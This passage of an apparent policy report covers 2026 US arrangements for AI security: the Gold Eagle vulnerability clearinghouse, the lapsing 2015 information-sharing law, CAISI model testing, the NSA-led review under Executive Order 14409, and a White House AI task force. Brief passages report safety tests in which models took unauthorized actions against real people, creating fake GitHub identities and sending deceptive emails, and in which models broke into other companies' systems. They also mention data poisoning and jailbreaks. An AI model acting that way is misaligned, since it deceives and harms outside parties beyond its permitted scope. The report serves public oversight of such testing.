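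These arguments support a shared channel between AI developers and the infrastructure sectors, but it does not have to be a new ISAC. The leading developers could join IT-ISAC, and the national council could pass their warnings to the other sectors. That would be cheaper and probably quicker, but it would work only if the developers agreed to join and existing members were willing to let an information technology group coordinate work on problems in hospitals and power plants. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, says in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that existing channels could probably handle some AI threats, but that it is too early to know whether others are fundamentally different.

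### Executive Order 14409 and the clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, while the AI-ISAC was still a proposal, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises new national security questions that agencies have to handle together. The order's policy is to work with companies to modernize information systems, protect American inventions from theft, and develop AI for defense.

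Unlike the Action Plan, the order consists of instructions, nearly all with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. Section 2 covers cyber defense:

- Officials responsible for military and national security systems had 30 days to make their cyber defense a priority.
- DHS, through CISA, had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian agencies' systems and to help infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.
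- The Treasury had 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA.
- The Office of Management and Budget had 30 days to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities.
- The government's personnel office had 60 days to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists.

Section 3 concerns voluntary government access to the most capable models before their release.

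Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse must coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and a patch corrects it. Companies participate voluntarily.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the order resemble those in Executive Order 14110, and that policy has moved from AI safety toward AI security. The clearinghouse's nearest predecessor is the pair of pilot projects in which DHS and the Department of Defense used AI to find flaws in government software. Trump's clearinghouse extends to the private sector and is supposed to keep running. AI also became far better at finding software flaws in the two years between, which probably explains the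 urgency better than any wish to restore Biden's program.

### What Gold Eagle does

The agencies set up the clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline, and said it was already receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities. The agencies may therefore have formed it on time.

Gold Eagle was a response to AI models becoming so good at finding software flaws that developers could not keep up with the reports. Several people might also report the same flaw. The problem is worst in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. CyberScoop describes the 2021 emergency over Log4j, an open-source logging tool built into many other products. CISA and companies spent months finding and fixing the affected systems, partly because few suppliers had recorded which open-source code they used.

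Reports enter through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA already used VINCE for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the software's maker about a flaw so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn of it. Gold Eagle software now checks AI-assisted reports first and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the disclosure rules become cases in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The maker can then write a patch, and Gold Eagle is supposed to help infrastructure companies decide how urgently to install it.

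SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. A White House official told reporters that the program would use leading closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. The administration did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic has said it would take part.

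Gold Eagle's scope may have shrunk within a month. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) says that CISA's fact sheet of 14 August recast the program as a way of sorting reports for VINCE, instead of the broad coordination system described in July. The fact sheet does describe Gold Eagle as a software capability that supplements existing work, but no official has announced an end to the other functions. In September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) still listed faster patching among the program's purposes. The fact sheet may cover only the part that was ready, and the rest may follow or be dropped without an announcement.

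At least one sector ISAC has joined the program. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says that WaterISAC will pass on useful information from the program to water utilities, and gives an address where they can apply to join directly.

Gold Eagle's existence and early activity are well established. Its effect is unclear because there are no known public figures on how many reports it has received, how many described real flaws, or how many led to patches.

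### Doubts about the design

Security specialists disagree about how much the clearinghouse can add. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said the private sector was already doing the work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard have each launched a coordination program. But Katie Moussouris of Luta Security thought a clearinghouse that confirms reports, removes duplicates and gets fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well.

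Coordinating the search for flaws will be harder, because researchers around the world can keep scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thought it more realistic for the government to keep its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, doubted that people would go to Gold Eagle first, but he thought the government had an important role in telling companies about flaws and how to respond. Agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can help a utility choose among hundreds of patches.

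The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that attackers could exploit flaws an average of seven days before patches arrived.

Staffing could limit the program. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Carnegie Mellon institute, handle the cases that reach VINCE. Moussouris said the center did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. The administration had sent its budget request to Congress before Trump signed the order. Unless Congress adds money, the agencies have to pay for the program from existing budgets.

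A database of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack a thousand separate projects when one break-in could yield all their secrets. Any central store carries this risk, including those that companies run, and the risk grows the longer reports wait for analysts.

Several specialists objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Moussouris said that vulnerability work depends on trust, and that software makers and researchers have spent decades building it with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. Stamos wanted the government to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the Treasury already works closely with them. The cuts at CISA may have made the Treasury look like the more practical choice in 2026, but no official has given that as the reason.

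### Why the clearinghouse does not replace the AI-ISAC

Gold Eagle and the AI-ISAC have different subjects, though they are easy to confuse. Both involve AI, cybersecurity and voluntary sharing, and CyberScoop introduced Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for AI cyber threat information.

| Feature | AI-ISAC, as proposed | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | DHS | Treasury |
| Subject | Threats to the security of AI, including attacks | Flaws in software, especially those that AI finds |
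| Typical report | Someone has poisoned a model's data | A widely used program has a bug |
| Typical result | A warning to members | A patch and advice on its urgency |
| Status in December 2026 | No known launch | Operating since July 2026 |

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* stresses that telling Gold Eagle about a flaw is separate from reporting a cyber attack in progress, which companies should still do through the existing channels.

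The difference would matter to a water utility that uses AI to control chlorine. If the program that runs the model has a bug that lets outsiders in, Gold Eagle could help get it fixed. But if an attacker slowly alters the sensor readings the model learns from, the software may be working as its makers intended, and no patch would solve the problem. The utility could best help others by describing the attack. It could tell CISA or WaterISAC, but no federal center is designed to pass the warning to AI developers and to every other sector that uses a similar system.

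The two bodies overlap because AI systems run on ordinary software and attackers often get in through ordinary bugs, so Gold Eagle may prevent some attacks on AI. It could also become the base for a broader center, since it already has a reporting platform and contacts with AI companies.

Trump did not mention the AI-ISAC in Executive Order 14409, either to cancel it or to assign its work to the Treasury. The clearinghouse may have displaced the AI-ISAC in practice by taking up the time of the same CISA officials, but there is no direct evidence of this.

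As of 12 November 2026, the government was still discussing how to get companies to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, says that a presidential task force on AI considered ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, but didn't adopt any. The task force would have had less reason to discuss this if the AI-ISAC or Gold Eagle had already solved the problem.

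### The 2015 law and its expiry date

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 because companies feared the legal consequences of sharing information. The law lets companies share signs of cyber threats, and ways to defend against them, with each other and the government. It limits their liability, exempts the sharing from antitrust law, and shields the information from public records requests. Sharing a document under the law does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice.

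Cybersecurity Dive reported when Gold Eagle launched that the program relies on these protections. An AI-ISAC would probably need them too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that Congress wrote the law after companies and others said they needed protection to share information.

Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years. Since then it has renewed it three times, for a few months each time.

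| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law lapsed | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it in the bill that ended a government shutdown | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renewed it after a gap of a few days | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Public Law 119-103 extended it | 11 December 2026 |

The first two renewals made no lasting change. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* describes a return of the same mechanisms and protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that companies could not tell whether to build long-term plans on them. Even specialists struggled to keep up, and briefings that Wiley and Faegre Drinker published in the week after the September extension still gave 30 September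 as the expiry date.

Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that some organizations stopped sharing threat information altogether during the 2025 lapse, until they were sure the protections had returned. He did not say how many. Information shared while the law was in force stays protected after a lapse, so a lapse puts only new sharing at risk.

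Participants in Gold Eagle may not feel safe sharing information even with the 2015 law in force. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that reporting vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The law partly addresses this concern by restricting the use of shared information for regulatory enforcement. But the Treasury leads Gold Eagle and also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, so a bank might reasonably want a clearer promise. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting companies to take part could be one of the program's biggest challenges.

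Wiley advises companies to check whether the law covers what they plan to share and, if it lapses, to look for protection in the terms of joining. A contract can require confidentiality, but it cannot by itself stop a third party from suing or create an antitrust exemption.

The law has wide support, and the administration has asked Congress to renew it for ten years. A House bill on AI would also renew it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Senator Rand Paul has raised concerns about government overreach. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, told Alger that he had the same concerns but thought it would be a mistake to open shared intelligence to public records requests or weaken the liability protection.

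Congress had not publicly agreed on a longer renewal by early December 2026. If it does nothing before 11 December, Gold Eagle can continue, but companies that report new flaws to it will not have the law's protection.

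## Who now tests AI models for national security risks?

The federal government still tests AI models for national security risks, but mostly with the consent of the companies that make them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with five large developers and can assess biological, chemical and cyber risks. Since June 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has also been responsible for deciding which new models are capable enough at hacking that the government should ask to see them early.

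Biden's reporting requirement for developers, the only compulsory part of the earlier system, ended when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Trump's June 2026 order again gave the government a formal role in checking new models, but only for cyber capabilities. Biological and chemical testing still depends largely on CAISI, which has $10 million a year, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its results.

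### What developers had to report under Biden

Biden's requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so most would have fallen below the main threshold.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters would therefore cross the main threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) equates the threshold with roughly 1 trillion parameters, though a smaller model would cross it if its developer used more data.

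Developers above either threshold had to tell Commerce about their training plans, who held the finished model, and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report the results of their tests for dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons easier to develop or finding and exploiting software flaws. Commerce could not use the reports to block a release. At first the order did not tell companies which tests to run, so a developer that had run only a few could report only those results.

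In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later, removing the instruction the rule was based on. The revocation could not repeal the Defense Production Act, which Biden had relied on, so a later President could try to use the same law to require reports again.

### How testing by agreement survived

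Testing was voluntary from the start. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department set up inside NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their new models. According to NIST, the institute's early work included a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart. In late 2024, the two institutes tested one model from each company, both times for biological and cyber abilities. The revocation did not affect the agreements because they did not depend on the reporting requirement.

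Commerce re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. It told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the new mission as standards and industry coordination rather than safety evaluation.

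A month later, the AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI work with developers and with agencies that have expertise in CBRN and cyber threats to evaluate frontier models. The plan also called for checking AI from rival countries for security weaknesses and signs of foreign influence.

CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. The likely reason is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April that could exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself. Within two months, the model had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic figures in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity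 in New Order* (2026).

Under the May agreements, companies give CAISI versions of their models with the safety guardrails reduced or removed, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This improves the tests because an ordinary model's refusal to answer a dangerous question shows that the safeguard works but not what the model knows, and someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards might get the answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the agreements, but that total does not show how many dealt with biology or chemistry.

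The announcement of the agreements soon disappeared from the Commerce website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI had to take it down while the White House worked on its upcoming AI order. The agreements apparently continued, since Insurance Journal still described all three companies as participants in June.

### CAISI's money, leaders and published work

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of what the British government gives its equivalent, which implies about $80 million a year for the British institute. CAISI has also lost staff and two directors. Collin Burns served for only days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, for a few months. According to the story, Fall resigned, but Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee on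 competition with China, cites reports that the White House forced out both men (Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees or the AI industry could influence its findings. Others thought being closer to the President might bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't judge either outcome while CAISI publishes nothing.

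CAISI stopped publishing reports around the time of the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the center to pause them while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected at the end of June. He wrote in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the center had played a leading role in showing the public how the top Chinese models compared with American ones and had found significant security vulnerabilities. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks the White House to let that work resume. Khanna complained in August that CAISI was withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

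The two lawmakers were therefore defending much the same work, on the capability, security and political content of Chinese models. That work matters to a hospital or power company considering a Chinese model, because a security flaw could let an attacker take control of the model. It reveals much less about whether any model, Chinese or American, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The clearest public examples of federal testing for biological risk are still the joint tests of 2024, and developers have replaced the models tested several times since.

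The Department of Energy does much of the testing for nuclear risks because it has the expertise and the secure laboratories. Under Executive Order 14110, it built tools to test models for nuclear and other threats. In 2024, its nuclear security agency also began working with Anthropic to test whether the company's models could help spread nuclear weapons. The revocation did not cancel that work, which rested on a partnership with the company. Much of the detail has to stay secret because even a list of good test questions could help a weapon maker.

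### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a May signing of the order after inviting top AI executives, and that the 2 June version was nearly identical to the postponed one.

The main change was to how long the government would have with a model. The signed order allows up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR Group treats the draft's 90 days as a maximum, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in May, describes access at least 90 days before public release. If Axios is right, companies won more than a cut from 90 days to 30, because a minimum also became a maximum.

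Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the system, in consultation with several White House officials and the Commerce Department. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), describes an arrangement that would work roughly as follows:

1. The agencies write a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks, and choose a threshold.
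2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA's director and others. A model that does is a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, mainly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

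In Trump's order, the 30 days are those before the model's release to other trusted partners, which normally comes earlier than public release. News reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. A company that gives banks a month with a new model before selling it to everyone could therefore show it to the government two months before the public launch. The extra time gives the government a better chance of finding a problem before many people have the model.

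Trump also stated that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for an approval system, but the statement does not limit what Congress can enact or what agencies can do under other laws. The statement does not mention compulsory reporting, so a requirement like Biden's would not obviously conflict with it, but would hardly fit the spirit of the order.

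The order never mentions CAISI, even though the center had been testing models since the Biden administration. CAISI can contribute through NIST, because the agencies must consult NIST's director via the Secretary of Commerce. CISA has a firmer role, since it helps design the system. Section 2 also requires it to help infrastructure operators obtain security tools, which can include covered frontier models. DHS therefore has some responsibility for distributing the strongest models to defenders, but the NSA decides which models are covered.

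*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final determination. The choice of the NSA makes sense for cyber capabilities because the agency breaks into foreign networks and defends American military ones, so its staff can recognize a dangerous hacking ability. But they have no comparable expertise in viruses or nerve agents.

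### What was in place after 1 August 2026

The agencies' deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that it had been finished on time, but didn't say what was in it or when companies would start to use it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials discussed it with AI companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls the text a draft and was unsure whether it was final. The White House had no plans to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

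Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people at or near the August meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (4 August 2026) describes a covered frontier model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk." Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Several officials would share the review, and the government would keep the models in high-security facilities and log everyone who used them.

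Such precautions are sensible because testing a powerful model can itself be dangerous. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026 in which two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards.

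Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but only the framework itself could show whose employees this means. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, which would significantly restrict a company that uses its unreleased models for its own research. However, the order calls for protection against insider risk in connection with the government's access, so the term may well refer to government employees.

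In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, describes extensive talks with developers but does not say which companies take part. The exclusion of open models is better established. The same article reports that the White House had told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models. Nolan points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American program would have been unlikely to cover them anyway. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that the framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government, and that Chinese developers have no such need.

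The government could still download a Chinese open model and test it without permission, as CAISI can for its published comparisons. But it cannot test the model before release or recall it afterwards. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion will become harder to defend as open models catch up with closed ones in cyber capability.

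No official list of participants is public. The table shows what is known about seven large companies. The last column refers to a separate promise that several executives signed with Trump on 29 September.

| Company | CAISI testing agreement | At the 4 August meeting | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2024 | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 | Yes | Signed |
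| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Yes | Not among the reported signers |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | Not named in reports | Signed |
| Meta | None known | Yes | Signed |
| Nvidia | None known | Yes | Signed |

According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework, but it is voluntary, so a company could agree and never submit a model. Kosiba's remarks later that month did not establish that the program was fully running or that any developer had used it. The NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos, but to test network defenses and look for weaknesses in foreign networks rather than to review a model before its release.

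### Pressure and promises outside the framework

The government had reviewed several models before the framework existed, and one of those reviews was not voluntary. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), it directed the company to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model with related capabilities and extra safeguards that had gone on public sale three days earlier. Forlini writes that the directive effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security with the government's help.

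As a side effect, the directive also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, Defense One reports. The NSA is responsible for judging such models, and Mythos 5 is one of the most important.

Other companies cooperated before launch. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance. They may have cooperated willingly, but they had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Campus Technology lists other kinds of pressure the government can apply, including its purchasing, research funding and classified contracts.

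The September accord added a promise by tech companies to police themselves. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies said they would adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and create board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

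External audits could eventually cover biological risk if companies include it in the controls that auditors check, but the reported terms do not require them to. The signers also left open the possibility of turning the steps into law, which would make the auditor's role much more important.

### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is unusually good at biology but about average for a new model in cyber, and the company plans to sell access without letting anyone download it. The table shows how each arrangement would treat this model.

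| Arrangement | Would it apply? | What the company has to do | What happens with the biology risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, at twice the main threshold | Report its training, security and test results to Commerce | The government receives the results of the company's own tests |
| CAISI agreement | Only if the company has signed one | No legal duty to sign | CAISI can test the model, but is not now publishing results |
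| Executive Order 14409 | Probably not | Nothing | The cyber benchmark does not measure it |
| September 2026 accord | Only if the company has signed | Keep a promise that no law enforces | Depends on what the company and its auditor choose to examine |

Under Biden's order, a company would have had to report a model if training it used enough computing, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Trump's order uses the model's cyber skills as the criterion instead, regardless of how much computing was used to train it.

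The answer for Executive Order 14409 is only "probably" because the threshold is secret. The NSA might set it low enough to include an average new model, although Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside. Officials could also read the phrase "national security risks" in the unpublished framework to include biology, but that would stretch the order, in which Trump tied the designation to a test of cyber capability.

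The NSA would probably designate a model that was exceptional in cyber but average in biology, and the government would ask for up to 30 days of access. A model with the opposite strengths, which could help a would-be poisoner, might reach the market with no federal test.

A smaller specialist model, trained mainly on genetic sequences, might use 2 × 10^24 operations in training. That is a hundredth of the first model's computing but twenty times Biden's biological threshold, so the developer would have had to report the model under his order. The developer might be a university laboratory or a small company, with no CAISI agreement and no place at a White House meeting. Under the 2026 arrangements, probably nobody in government would ask about the model.

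### Is voluntary testing enough?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it has given the government more useful access than Biden's requirement did. Commerce could demand paperwork from developers, but under CAISI's agreements government scientists examine the models themselves, with safeguards reduced. Companies may share more when they trust the testers and don't expect a regulator to use the findings against them. The agreements can also change quickly as the technology changes.

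Measuring what a model can do is also better in principle than counting the operations used to train it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. A benchmark can measure dangerous abilities directly, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

Some people think the administration's scheme is already too restrictive. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, told Nolan that officials were building a de facto licensing system behind closed doors, and that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The episode with Anthropic lends his argument some support. A company that knows the government might restrict its product after launch has good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory, but there is no published standard for passing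 it.

People who want stronger oversight have also criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules, and Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the dispute had reached the courts by early September.

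Keeping the test questions secret is justified, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. These reasons do not apply to the rules for who takes part, how long a review lasts or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. First, research centers that already do secure work for the Defense Department would check the NSA's assessments, since the agency now both sets the standard and applies it. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take time, but Liu argues that this is manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and secure facilities.

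Neither proposal would add biological or chemical risk to the benchmark. One expert at IAPS, an AI policy research institute, called the order's focus on cyber capabilities understandable but added a caveat about future frontier models. The focus makes sense partly because AI had already caused cyber harm by mid-2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests. No comparable biological incident is known, but an epidemic is usually harder to contain than an attack on a computer network, so waiting for a first case is a worse policy for biology than for cybersecurity.

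For CBRN risks, CAISI's lack of any duty to act is a bigger problem than the voluntary basis of its agreements. The five companies that have signed make many of the strongest American models, and they would probably keep cooperating to protect their reputations. But no presidential order now in force is known to require CAISI to test for biological or chemical risk on a schedule, to tell DHS what it finds, or to act if a model does badly. In 2024 the CWMD Office recommended deciding in advance which model answers would be too dangerous. CAISI may have set such limits privately, but a developer outside its agreements would have no way of knowing them.

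Several members of Congress have proposed making review mandatory. Without Congress, Trump could add biological and chemical benchmarks to section 3 and assign them to agencies with scientists in those fields, while keeping the 30-day limit and the bar on licensing. CAISI would be a natural candidate to run the unclassified part, but on its present budget, $10 million would have to cover that work, its cyber tests and its studies of Chinese models.

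## Which part of government now leads on AI threats to the homeland?

No single agency leads. By December 2026, the Treasury ran the clearinghouse for software flaws, the National Security Agency (NSA) decided which new models were capable enough at hacking to need an early review, and the Commerce Department tested models. A White House task force, which President Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, was supposed to coordinate their work.

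DHS is still legally required to coordinate the protection of critical infrastructure, but public accounts of the task force did not mention CISA, the part of DHS that does this work. Members of Congress and outside groups have proposed several ways to settle who is responsible for what, but none is known to have taken effect.

### How the lead moved away from DHS

Under Executive Order 14110, an official who wanted an overall picture of AI threats inside the country would have started with DHS. It collected the infrastructure assessments, wrote the CBRN report and chaired the board where AI developers met infrastructure companies. But DHS did not run all of the government's work on AI risk. AI developers reported to Commerce, the Department of Energy built tests for nuclear threats, and a White House AI Council, which included the Secretary of Homeland Security, coordinated the agencies.

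| Work | Lead under Executive Order 14110 | Lead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing AI risks to infrastructure | DHS, using reports from the sector agencies | No known yearly assessment; a task force committee covers infrastructure |
| Assessing AI and CBRN threats | DHS, through the CWMD Office | No clear lead |
| Testing the screening of DNA orders | DHS | Commerce, through NIST |
| Using AI to find software flaws | DHS and Defense | Treasury, with help from CISA |
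| Reviewing new AI models | Commerce | NSA for cyber capability; Commerce for voluntary tests |
| Consulting AI developers on infrastructure | DHS, through the AI Safety and Security Board | White House task force |

The revocation ended DHS's assignments without giving them to anyone else. Trump assigned most of the new roles in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could hack. A week before he signed the June order on AI security, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cited two sources who said CISA already had a secondary role in the response to Mythos. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early calls about the model, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led them.

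The June order gave CISA part of the work, including joint responsibility with the Treasury and the NSA for designing the classified tests of new models. In practice, Commerce also kept a large role. In October, sources told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that Commerce officials managed the voluntary reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is compatible with the order, since the NSA can decide which models qualify while Commerce handles the reviews, but companies may not know which agency to contact.

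### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on Truth Social, his social media site, on 4 October 2026. Its name reflects an order he had signed five days earlier, which, according to the White House, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." He put four officials in charge of the task force.

| Leader | Regular job | Role in the task force |
|---|---|---|
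| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; helps lead work on the September accord with AI companies |
| Emil Michael | Technology chief at the Department of Defense | Vice chair; leads the committee on reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Leads the committee on critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility |

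The other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Ruberry does not list the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the list may be incomplete.

Trump wrote that the group would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). So far, its duties toward infrastructure operators are mostly to listen to them. Kupor told Curi that he would start by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for input.

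The task force has more definite plans for AI companies. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a group meant to carry out the September accord. Michael's committee has to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (getting around a model's safeguards). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards.

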